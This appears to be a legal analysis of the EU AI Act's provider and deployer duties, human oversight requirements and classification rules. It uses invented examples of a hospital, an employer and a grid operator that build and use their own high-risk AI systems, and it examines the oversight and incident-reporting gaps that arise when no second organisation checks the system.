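# Organisations that both build and use high-risk AI: role conflicts, human oversight and AI risk management posts

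## The two legal roles and the duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives different duties to the organisation that builds an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it two years later. Both roles carry the heaviest duties when the system is high-risk, which broadly means that a failure could injure people or cause them to lose something as important as a job. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, but one that writes its own software and uses it on its own patients can also be the provider, and then it has both sets of duties.

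Human oversight is one of those duties. People supervise the system while it runs and can disregard its output, override it or stop it. The Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer to choose those people.

### Provider and deployer

Article 3 of the Act defines both roles, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its current wording. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. "Putting into service" includes starting to use one's own system for its intended purpose, so an organisation that has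 never sold software can still be a provider.

In medicine, a company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans is the provider, and the hospital whose radiologists use it is the deployer. In hiring, a software vendor provides a CV-sorting tool and the company with the vacancy deploys it. In critical infrastructure, an engineering firm might provide a system that closes a gas valve when pressure readings become dangerous, and the gas network deploys it. Under the Act, the employer may assign oversight to the radiologist, recruiter or control-room operator, who then becomes the overseer. These people are not deployers themselves, because they act under their employer's authority.

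### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is itself a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

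The use-based route to high-risk status, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III under eight areas. These uses include hiring, such as software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. They also include safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them automatically from their personal data. A tool that scores job applicants does this almost by definition.

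The 2026 amendment also redefined "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only efficiency, convenience or performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception could matter a good deal to infrastructure operators, where an optimisation tool may feed into a dangerous system. The Commission published draft guidance on such questions on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5). The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

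Software for diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device. Devices in class IIa and above need an assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, so AI devices in those classes are high-risk by the product route. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under Article 5(5) of the Medical Devices Regulation need no notified body. They therefore do not meet the conditions of Article 6(1) of the AI Act, according to guidance from the EU's coordination group for medical devices (MDCG, 2025). The same model can thus be high-risk when a manufacturer sells it but fall outside the product route when a hospital builds it. The hospital's system is high-risk only if the hospital fails the conditions of the in-house exemption or the use appears in Annex III.

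### Three invented organisations

Three invented organisations serve as running examples from here on. Each has built an AI system and uses it itself.

The hospital has a model that uses vital signs and blood results to estimate the likelihood that each emergency department patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A high score raises an alert and moves the patient up the queue. The model therefore falls under point 5(d) of Annex III, which includes emergency triage. On an ordinary ward, under the in-house exemption, the same model would probably not be high-risk. In the emergency department, the nurses and doctors on shift oversee the model.

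The employer has a tool that ranks applicants by their CVs. The employer's recruiters look at the ranking and decide whom to invite. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers the tool, and the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply because the tool profiles people.

The grid operator runs a regional electricity network. Its AI component predicts when a power line is about to overload and proposes which line to disconnect, and control-room engineers accept or reject the proposal. The component is meant to prevent harm to people and equipment, so it is a safety component under point 2 of Annex III. A tool that forecast demand only to cut costs would have been harder to classify.

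### How Articles 14 and 26 divide oversight

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures have to fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it runs.

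Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure, and the provider may use either or both. The provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible. For example, the hospital's developers might show the readings behind each score and add a button that restores the ordinary queue. The provider can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a senior nurse reviews the queue every hour. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions, though the deployer stays free to organise its own staff and resources. On paper, a provider could therefore leave nearly all of the oversight to the deployer's procedures, as long as the oversight still fits the risk.

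Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must make possible for its overseers:

1. They can understand what the system does well and badly, and monitor it closely enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions. An emergency nurse might need to know that the sepsis alert is less reliable for patients with few blood results on file.
2. They can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, and all three invented systems do that.
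3. They can interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees "82" next to a name has to know whether it is a probability, a percentile or a score with no fixed meaning.
4. They can decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. They can intervene or stop the system, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state is the hard part for the grid operator, because switching off a protective component leaves the lines without its protection.

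An inspector can check much of the ability to override or stop the system by trying the controls. Understanding, interpretation and awareness of bias depend on the person, and even a good manual from the provider may not produce them. Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not require anyone to use them. A system whose overseers accept every output might arguably still comply, if the design gave them a fair chance to do otherwise. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) supports the opposite reading. Since the article does not apply yet, the courts have not had to decide between these readings.

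The deployer's half of the duty is much shorter. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires in paragraph 2 that the deployer assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these terms. A sensible reading is that the overseer can recognise a wrong output, has trained on this particular system, may override it without first asking a manager, and has enough time to do the job. But Article 26(2) does not specify a qualification, a number of training hours, a limit on how many outputs one person may review, or a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

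Article 9, on risk management, links the two roles by requiring the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must in turn monitor the system in use and inform the provider where relevant. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell both the provider (or distributor) and the authorities.

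### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. All three invented organisations fall under the December 2027 date.

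Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. An organisation that conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published for the purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Organisations designing human oversight now have no harmonised standard for it.

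Under Article 111(2), the Act's duties apply to operators of a system already in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the employer starts using its CV ranking tool in November 2027 and never changes the design, it could stay outside Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely. A team that keeps improving its own model will find it hard to stay exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. This deadline appears in an article about systems already on the market or in service, so a public hospital that launches a new system in 2028 would be unwise to rely on it, although Cooley presents it as a general extension for public-authority systems.

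For medical devices, even the 2028 date is unsettled. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly, and a reform of the medical device regulations may do something similar for devices. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that devices could leave the AI Act this way. It has a stake in the outcome because its members assess products for a living. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's original proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) puts the Parliament's vote in December 2026. Under the current Article 2(2), the relief for Section B products covers only systems that are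 high-risk by the product route, so it would not cover the invented hospital's alert, which is high-risk as emergency triage.

### The weaker duty of AI literacy

The duty on staff AI literacy in Article 4 has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, since February 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause.

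The Omnibus weakened this duty just before enforcement began. Under the old text, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, and under a new sentence they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Because the duty now concerns effort rather than a result, which even the old text required only softly, an employer that runs a suitable course and keeps a record of it has a decent case even if its recruiters learned little. Providers and deployers still carry the obligation, although the Commission and the member states gained tasks of their own, such as publishing practical examples. Cooley's description of the duty as shifting towards the Commission and the member states is therefore a little loose.

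The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so from December 2027 the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the necessary competence and training, regardless of what Article 4 allows for other staff. Until then, Article 4 is the Act's only general requirement concerning the hospital nurses' knowledge of the alert they work with.

### Laws outside the EU

Other legislatures have drawn a similar line between builders and users. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, set out separate duties for "developers" and "deployers" of high-risk AI and required both to use reasonable care to protect against algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026. An organisation operating in Colorado should check whether the act has since been amended or repealed before relying on it.

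## Establishing whether an organisation holds both roles

Most organisations know when they are using an AI system, but they can also become its provider without noticing. An organisation's role can differ from one system to another. For example, a hospital may be the provider of its own sepsis alert but only the deployer of twenty products it has bought.

### Systems built for own use

An organisation that builds a system and uses it itself holds both roles, because own use for the intended purpose counts as putting into service under Article 3(11).

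Much depends on the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines by what the provider has written in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and any promotional material. In-house teams rarely write promotional material, and a small team may not have written instructions either. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, providers should describe the system's functions and contexts of use unambiguously. An in-house team should write this description before launch, because the provider must assess the intended use before putting the system into service, and a high-risk system must conform from that moment.

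Adding a human decision-maker does not change the classification. Even if the employer required a recruiter to confirm every ranking, the classification would depend on the system's listed purpose under the European Commission's draft, which treats human oversight as a requirement that the Act imposes after classification. Dividing the system into parts does little to avoid the classification either. If the grid operator used one module to predict overloads and another to choose the line, the Commission would classify the two together because their joint output shapes the decision.

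### Systems built by a contractor

Commissioning a system can also make an organisation its provider. If the hospital pays a software firm to write the sepsis model and launches it as its own, the hospital is the provider and the firm is a supplier. If the firm sells the same model to several hospitals under its own brand, the firm is the provider and each hospital is a deployer.

Many internal tools carry no name, and Article 3 does not explain what "under its own name" means for them. A sensible approach is to look at who commissioned the system, who decided on its purpose and whom the documentation names as provider. The parties should agree in the contract, before first use, which of them is the provider. Otherwise each may assume that the other is, and neither will assess the system.

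Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers are exempt if they release their tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model. A hospital that builds on a free software library therefore has no right to help from the library's developers.

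### How a deployer becomes a provider

An organisation that buys a finished product starts as a deployer. Under Article 25(1), it becomes the provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

**Rebranding** means putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. The Act lets the parties assign the obligations differently by contract, an option it offers only for rebranding. An employer whose logo appears on a purchased application portal would do well to agree such a contract, since Article 25 sets no minimum for how prominent the name must be.

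Article 3(23) defines a **substantial modification** as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through the case of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The paper is less certain about smaller changes:

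- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, with no new data or features.
- HR retrains the model every so often on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift its performance between demographic groups.
- HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu.

In each case, much depends on which changes the vendor foresaw in its assessment. A vendor that built a settings menu presumably expected customers to use it, so changing those settings looks safest, within the range the vendor documented. Retraining is riskier unless the vendor planned for it. The retailer can't tell from its own records which changes the assessment covers, so it has to ask the vendor. Schnurr points out that vendors have a strategic choice, because a narrow assessment leaves more of the reassessment to others.

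A series of minor changes can also amount to a substantial one. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider checking for this periodically, but wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Schnurr's paper is part of a Centre on Regulation in Europe series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold for what counts as substantial.

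A provider that substantially modifies its system remains the provider, but it must carry out a new conformity assessment.

An organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of a system that was not originally high-risk. Suppose a grid operator bought a demand forecasting tool to reduce costs, and its engineers began using the forecasts to decide which power line to disconnect in an emergency. The operator could become the provider even if it had not changed the tool's code.

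In all three situations, the original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system. Under Article 25(2) in Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, the vendor must still cooperate with the new provider, including by sharing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An organisation that ignores such a restriction takes on all the provider's duties and may get no help with them. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the vendor could still owe help as a supplier under Article 25(4), which has no matching exception.

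### A general-purpose model that ranks applicants

Many organisations now build on a general-purpose AI system, such as a chat assistant that runs on a large language model. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses such a system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the model a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even though it never trained or altered the model.

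Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if a vendor presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose, which makes the vendor's system high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as in effect a presumption. It notes that many vendors advertise uses in HR and recruitment, and that an exclusion in the terms of service may not be enough to rebut the presumption.

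The draft could therefore shift the provider role back to the vendor, because the change-of-purpose rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The company in Schnurr's example would probably still be a provider, because a tool with its own prompt, CV intake and ranked output is arguably a new AI system, which the company developed and put into service itself. The same would apply to the employer in the running example if its ranking tool relied on a licensed model.

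An ordinary assistant that all employees can use is a harder case. HR staff may ask it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr is unsure whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. If the vendor promotes recruitment as a use, the employer has a fair case that it is only a deployer. If the vendor clearly excludes recruitment and the employer still lets HR rank candidates with the assistant, the employer is more likely to be the provider, and the vendor need not cooperate. A plain summary might count as a preparatory task under Article 6(3) and so not be classed as high-risk, but automatic scoring would not qualify, because it is profiling.

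AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, fit the rules even less well. An agent with access to a company's email and files might begin sorting job applications as part of a broader task, even though nobody deployed it for hiring. Article 25(1)(c) applies when somebody has modified a system's purpose. Under the Commission's draft, an agent's linked actions count as one system when together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. It is unclear what happens when nobody intended that purpose. Until this is settled, the safest course is to keep agents away from applicant data unless the organisation has decided to use them for recruitment.

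### Companies in the same group

Articles 3 and 25 have no special rule for corporate groups, so the definitions apply to each legal entity separately. Suppose the employer's parent company develops the CV ranking tool and gives it to its subsidiaries. The parent is the provider, because supplying a system to a deployer for first use counts as putting it into service, even if it is supplied for free. Each subsidiary that recruits with the tool is a deployer.

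The parent company in this group holds both roles only if it also uses the tool, for example for its own vacancies or in a shared recruitment office. A subsidiary that uses the tool can take on both roles by substantially modifying its copy, which makes it a provider as well. The group should record which company uses the tool and under whose authority, because a shared office that screens applicants for five subsidiaries could make more than one of them a deployer.

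This separation may be mostly formal. The same managers may control both companies, and the people who oversee the tool may answer to the people who built it.

### Prototypes that stay in use

Research teams often build systems that their colleagues come to rely on. Article 2(6) excludes from the Act systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

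Article 60 provides a regulated way to carry out such tests on high-risk systems. According to Schnurr, its conditions include a testing plan, registration, oversight by the authorities and participants' informed consent. A test that meets the conditions does not count as putting the system into service.

The hospital's sepsis model could pass through all of these stages. Data scientists are doing development work while they run it on last year's records. Next they might run it on current patients but hide the scores from staff. This is a grey area because the conditions are real but nobody's treatment depends on the output. Once nurses see the scores, the hospital is testing in real-world conditions. If the trial ends and the alert stays on because the nurses find it useful, the hospital has put the system into service for its own use and is its provider. Publishing further papers about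 the alert won't bring it back under Article 2(6), because research is no longer its only purpose.

Osborne Clarke argues in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that research tools that sort study participants by biometric signals would not benefit from any research exemption, because classification follows the intended purpose. That seems too strong for a tool that serves only research, since Article 2(6) excludes it from the Act before classification arises. The warning is fair for tools whose output also guides participants' care.

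Stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reposts a Commission statement. Meanwhile, an organisation can give every prototype an end date and name someone who must switch it off or have it assessed on that date.

### Devices made in hospitals

Hospitals have an exemption of their own. Article 5(5) of the Medical Devices Regulation lets a health institution in the EU make and use its own devices without meeting most of the regulation's requirements, although the general safety and performance requirements still apply. The main conditions are these:

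- The institution does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It documents why no equivalent device on the market can meet the needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It publishes a declaration about the device, reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

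A hospital that shares its model with a separately incorporated partner hospital no longer meets the first condition. It then becomes an ordinary manufacturer, and most diagnostic software would need assessment by a notified body.

Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), exempt devices fall outside the product route because no outside body has to assess them. The guidance is not binding, although the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed it.

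The coordination group's reading fits the wording of Article 6(1) better, although the European Commission's 2026 draft offers some support for the opposite view. The draft states that classification depends on whether the law places the product under enhanced scrutiny, not on which assessment procedure the manufacturer chooses. One could argue that the same principle covers a hospital that avoids this scrutiny simply by building a device instead of buying one. But the draft is discussing laws that let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards, which it treats as equivalent to an outside assessment. The in-house exemption has no such substitute, and no outside assessment is compulsory for the device.

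Sources similarly disagree about class I, the lowest class of medical device, which manufacturers mostly certify themselves. Osborne Clarke argues that manufacturers cannot use self-certification to avoid high-risk status for class I software. This view is hard to reconcile with the coordination group's table, in which ordinary class I devices do not meet the conditions of Article 6(1).

The use-based route still applies to exempt devices, and Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft as applying the two routes in parallel. The draft's examples of high-risk uses include a system that prioritises emergency department patients, even if it performs no clinical assessment. The draft excludes tools that manage appointments, identify patients or transcribe emergency calls.

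A less obvious risk for hospitals is biometric categorisation, another use listed in Annex III. According to Osborne Clarke, the draft covers systems that infer health information from biometric data and sort people by it. The draft counts heartbeats and electrocardiograms as biometric data, and gives the example of a system that uses the way people walk to assign them to early or advanced stages of disease. The sepsis model sorts patients by risk using their vital signs, so it could conceivably fall under this heading even on an ordinary ward, where emergency triage is not at issue. A hospital with a similar model should either record why it thinks the heading does not apply or treat the model as high-risk.

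The 2026 amendment added relief for regulated products in Article 2(13). It allows limits on particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems, the requirements and the extent of the relief. Article 2(13) applies only to systems that are high-risk by the product route, so it does not cover an exempt hospital device that is high-risk because of its use. It also does not change Article 26, which includes the duty to assign competent overseers.

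Osborne Clarke notes that the pending revision of the device rules includes proposed new classification rules for medical software, which may change which products need a notified body. Article 6(1) relies on that requirement, so a device could gain or lose high-risk status without any change to the AI Act.

### Guidance still to come

The Commission's classification guidelines still appear to be in draft as of early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

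The separate guidelines on Article 25 do not seem to have appeared either. The Commission must write them, along with guidance on substantial modification, under the provision reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. These documents are the most likely to settle the questions about retraining and general-purpose assistants. For now, an organisation in doubt should record its reasoning and the version of the draft it relied on.

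### The three invented organisations

All three organisations hold both roles. The table is based on the assumptions that each built its system with its own staff and that the hospital meets every condition of the in-house exemption.

| Organisation | Why it is the provider | Why it is the deployer | Why the system is high-risk | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with a sepsis alert | It built the model and put it into service for its own use | Its emergency staff use the alert under its authority | Emergency triage, Annex III point 5(d); the product route does not apply | Giving the model to a separate legal entity would end the exemption and probably add the product route |
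| Employer with a CV ranking tool | It built the tool and put it into service; a licensed model inside would probably make no difference | Its recruiters use the ranking under its authority | Recruitment, Annex III point 4(a); profiling rules out the Article 6(3) exemption | Buying a finished tool and using it unchanged, under the vendor's name, would make the employer only a deployer |
| Grid operator with an overload predictor | It built the component and put it into service in its own control room | Its engineers use the proposals under its authority | Safety component in electricity supply, Annex III point 2 | If a sister company ran the network with the component, the sister company would be the deployer and the operator only the provider |

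## What is lost when no second organisation checks

The AI Act has no separate rules for a combined-role organisation, one that is both provider and deployer of the same system. Such an organisation owes all the duties of both roles. But many of these duties involve one organisation informing, warning or checking another, and in the cases of the hospital, the employer and the grid operator, there is no second organisation.

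Much of what the Act requires of a provider is procedure and paperwork, which is most useful when somebody reads it critically. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and had four raters sort them. Only 27 dealt directly with a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data or automation bias, while 40 required a process and 20 required a document. The exact shares are uncertain because the raters all came from one institution, agreed least about the AI-specific group and worked from the text before the 2026 amendments.

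### Duties that merge without harm

Some duties can be met just as well when one organisation is both provider and deployer. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months, and one archive can satisfy both articles. The provider must specify the input data where appropriate, and the deployer must ensure that the data it controls are relevant and representative. A hospital whose own laboratory supplies the blood results is well placed to do both.

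Article 9(5), on the deployer's knowledge and the setting of use, may become easier to meet. The hospital's developers can ask its nurses what they know, watch a night shift and check their training records, whereas an outside vendor has to guess. The developers could still go wrong by testing the alert on the few nurses who helped design it and assuming that an agency nurse on her first shift will read it the same way.

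Duties towards outsiders also remain in force. Under Article 26(11), the employer must tell applicants that it uses the ranking tool on them, and the hospital must tell patients about the alert. Both must register their systems in an EU database that is largely open to the public, while the grid operator must register its system at national level.

### Instructions for use

Article 13 requires instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, the oversight measures and any changes the provider has planned. Schnitzer and colleagues classed 14 of the article's 16 requirements as documentation.

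When a hospital buys an AI alert from a vendor, the instructions are part of what it pays for. The hospital can complain if they are unclear, and can cite them if the alert performs worse than the stated accuracy. When a hospital builds its own alert, the developers may see little point in writing down what they already know, but the nurses did not build the model and need the information as much as a customer's nurses would.

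The deployer has to follow the instructions for use, so those instructions also define correct use. Suppose they require a senior nurse to review the queue every hour, but on busy nights she manages it only every three hours. If a vendor wrote the rule, the hospital is breaking it and has to find more staff or negotiate with the vendor. If the hospital wrote the rule, it can change "hourly" to "regularly". That might be sensible, since the hourly rule may have been unrealistic, but it could also remove a safeguard without anyone outside the department having to agree. A looser review schedule might not count as a substantial modification.

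### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The provider must follow a written plan, for which the Commission has to publish a template by 2 September 2027. If the provider has reason to think that the system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

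In a combined-role organisation, much of this communication becomes a conversation between colleagues. That may well be quicker and better informed than a letter to a vendor. It also leaves less of a record than a message between two companies, which has a date and a recipient who may later ask what happened to it. The provider's quality management system must include procedures for reporting serious incidents, but the organisation writes those procedures itself.

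A vendor can also learn from many customers at once. If the alert fails in some rare way about once a year in each hospital, a vendor with forty customers could hear of about three cases a month. A hospital that built its own system would take about three years to see three cases.

An organisation that both builds and uses a high-risk system must still report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to do so no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one aim of this duty. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, notes that a deployer would have 24 hours to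 inform the provider. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft and gives the same start dates for reporting as for the other high-risk duties.

When one organisation builds a high-risk AI system and another uses it, both must report serious incidents to the authorities, even if the other would rather wait or would be embarrassed. Each also knows that the other may report first. When a single organisation does both, its decision to stay silent is enough to keep the authorities from hearing of an incident.

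The 15-day deadline also creates a difficulty, because it runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. In a combined-role organisation, it could start when a senior nurse connects an injury with the alert, even if the developers hear of it a week later.

The wording of Article 73 may also leave a gap for in-house systems. Paragraph 1 covers systems "placed on the Union market", while Article 20 covers systems placed on the market or put into service. Read literally, the reporting duty would not cover a system that an organisation used only in-house. Paragraph 9 mentions systems put into service, which suggests the legislators meant to include them. For medical devices, paragraph 10 limits Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights, presumably because the device rules have their own reporting system for injuries. But the in-house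 exemption releases a hospital from most of those rules. A hospital could conclude from these provisions together that, as provider, it need not report a patient's injury at all.

The deployer's duty closes most of this gap. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the authorities immediately of a serious incident, with no exception for devices or for systems built in-house. The hospital should therefore report, and check whether national law requires a separate report. Freshfields points out that Article 73 covers only incidents involving fundamental rights where another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting, as the rules on critical infrastructure and network security may do for the grid operator. The operator would then report a blackout under those rules.

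### Conformity assessment without a customer

Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include all three invented uses. Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. The same rule applies to a vendor that sells a CV ranking tool, so an employer that builds its own tool does not avoid an outside assessment that the vendor would have faced.

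However, no customer checks a tool that an employer builds for itself. Before a bought tool goes into use, the purchasing department can ask for test results, run a trial or choose a competitor. If the tool comes through an importer or distributor, Articles 23 and 24 require that firm to check for the CE marking and the instructions. A public authority may not use a high-risk system if it finds that the provider has not registered it in the EU database as required, but an authority that is also the provider is checking its own registration.

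Internal control also has no rule that separates the assessor from the developer, although the Act requires such a separation elsewhere. Under Article 28(4), when a national authority approves notified bodies, the people who decide must be different from those who made the assessment. In the hospital, the same data scientist could write the model, test it and prepare the declaration of conformity. Article 9(8) requires testing against thresholds that the provider set beforehand. If the model catches 82% of sepsis cases in testing, a team under pressure could then set the threshold at 80%, and nobody outside would easily find out. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the data sets, and in some cases the source code, but these powers are of little use until an authority decides to investigate.

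It is unclear which assessment procedure applies to the hospital. Under the amended Article 43(3) in Osborne Clarke's edition, a system that falls under both Annex III and a product law such as the Medical Devices Regulation follows that law's procedure. The in-house exemption frees the hospital from that procedure. One could argue that no assessment is then required, but carrying out internal control would be safer, since Article 16 requires every provider of a high-risk system to assess it before first use.

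Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to more of the systems in Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to assess them.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, so it applies to the hospital. A city council would need an assessment for a hiring tool, but a private employer normally would not. Critical infrastructure is exempt, including the grid operator's component.

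In its Article 27 assessment, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if those risks occur. In similar cases, Article 27(2) lets the deployer rely on an assessment the provider has already done. A hospital that bought its alert can check the vendor's assessment against conditions on its own wards, whereas one that built the alert may end up relying on its own earlier assessment. Its developers might have checked whether the model works equally well for men and women, but not how a patient who doesn't speak the local language could contest a low place in the queue.

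On the other hand, the developers' assessment was about this particular hospital, so it may fit better than a vendor's general document. The deployer must also send the results to an outside body, the market surveillance authority, but the article does not require the authority to approve them.

### The conflict of interest

The weakened duties matter more because people inside a combined-role organisation often have some reason not to look for faults. When the alert misses a case of sepsis, the cause might be the model, a late blood test or an overcrowded department. The developers are usually best placed to tell which, but their own work is in question, so even honest developers may give the model the benefit of the doubt.

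The law leaves much to the provider's judgement. Schnitzer and colleagues found that all 18 requirements in Article 9 concern the process of risk management, so the provider must largely work out for itself which risks its system has. Article 9(5) also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement too. A separate deployer that takes a stricter view can decline to buy the system. In a combined-role organisation, the people who accept the risk as provider may also decide to use the system.

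Sunk costs, the money and effort that cannot be recovered, often influence decisions about whether to stop a project, though they should not. A hospital that has spent two years building an alert may be slower to abandon it than one that pays an annual licence fee. The difference is one of degree, because a customer has also trained its staff and connected the product to its records. But a customer that stops can blame the vendor and perhaps recover some money, while an in-house team has to admit that its own project failed. Similarly, an organisation that both builds and uses a system describes its own faults in incident reports, where a customer would mostly describe someone else's.

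The conflict is sharpest when one manager is responsible for both delivery and safety. Suppose the hospital's head of digital services has promised the board that the alert will be running by March. In April the nurses report that it misses patients with few blood results. If the same manager decides whether to suspend the alert under Article 26(5), suspending it means giving the board bad news. With a bought alert, someone at the vendor would be mainly responsible for the delivery date.

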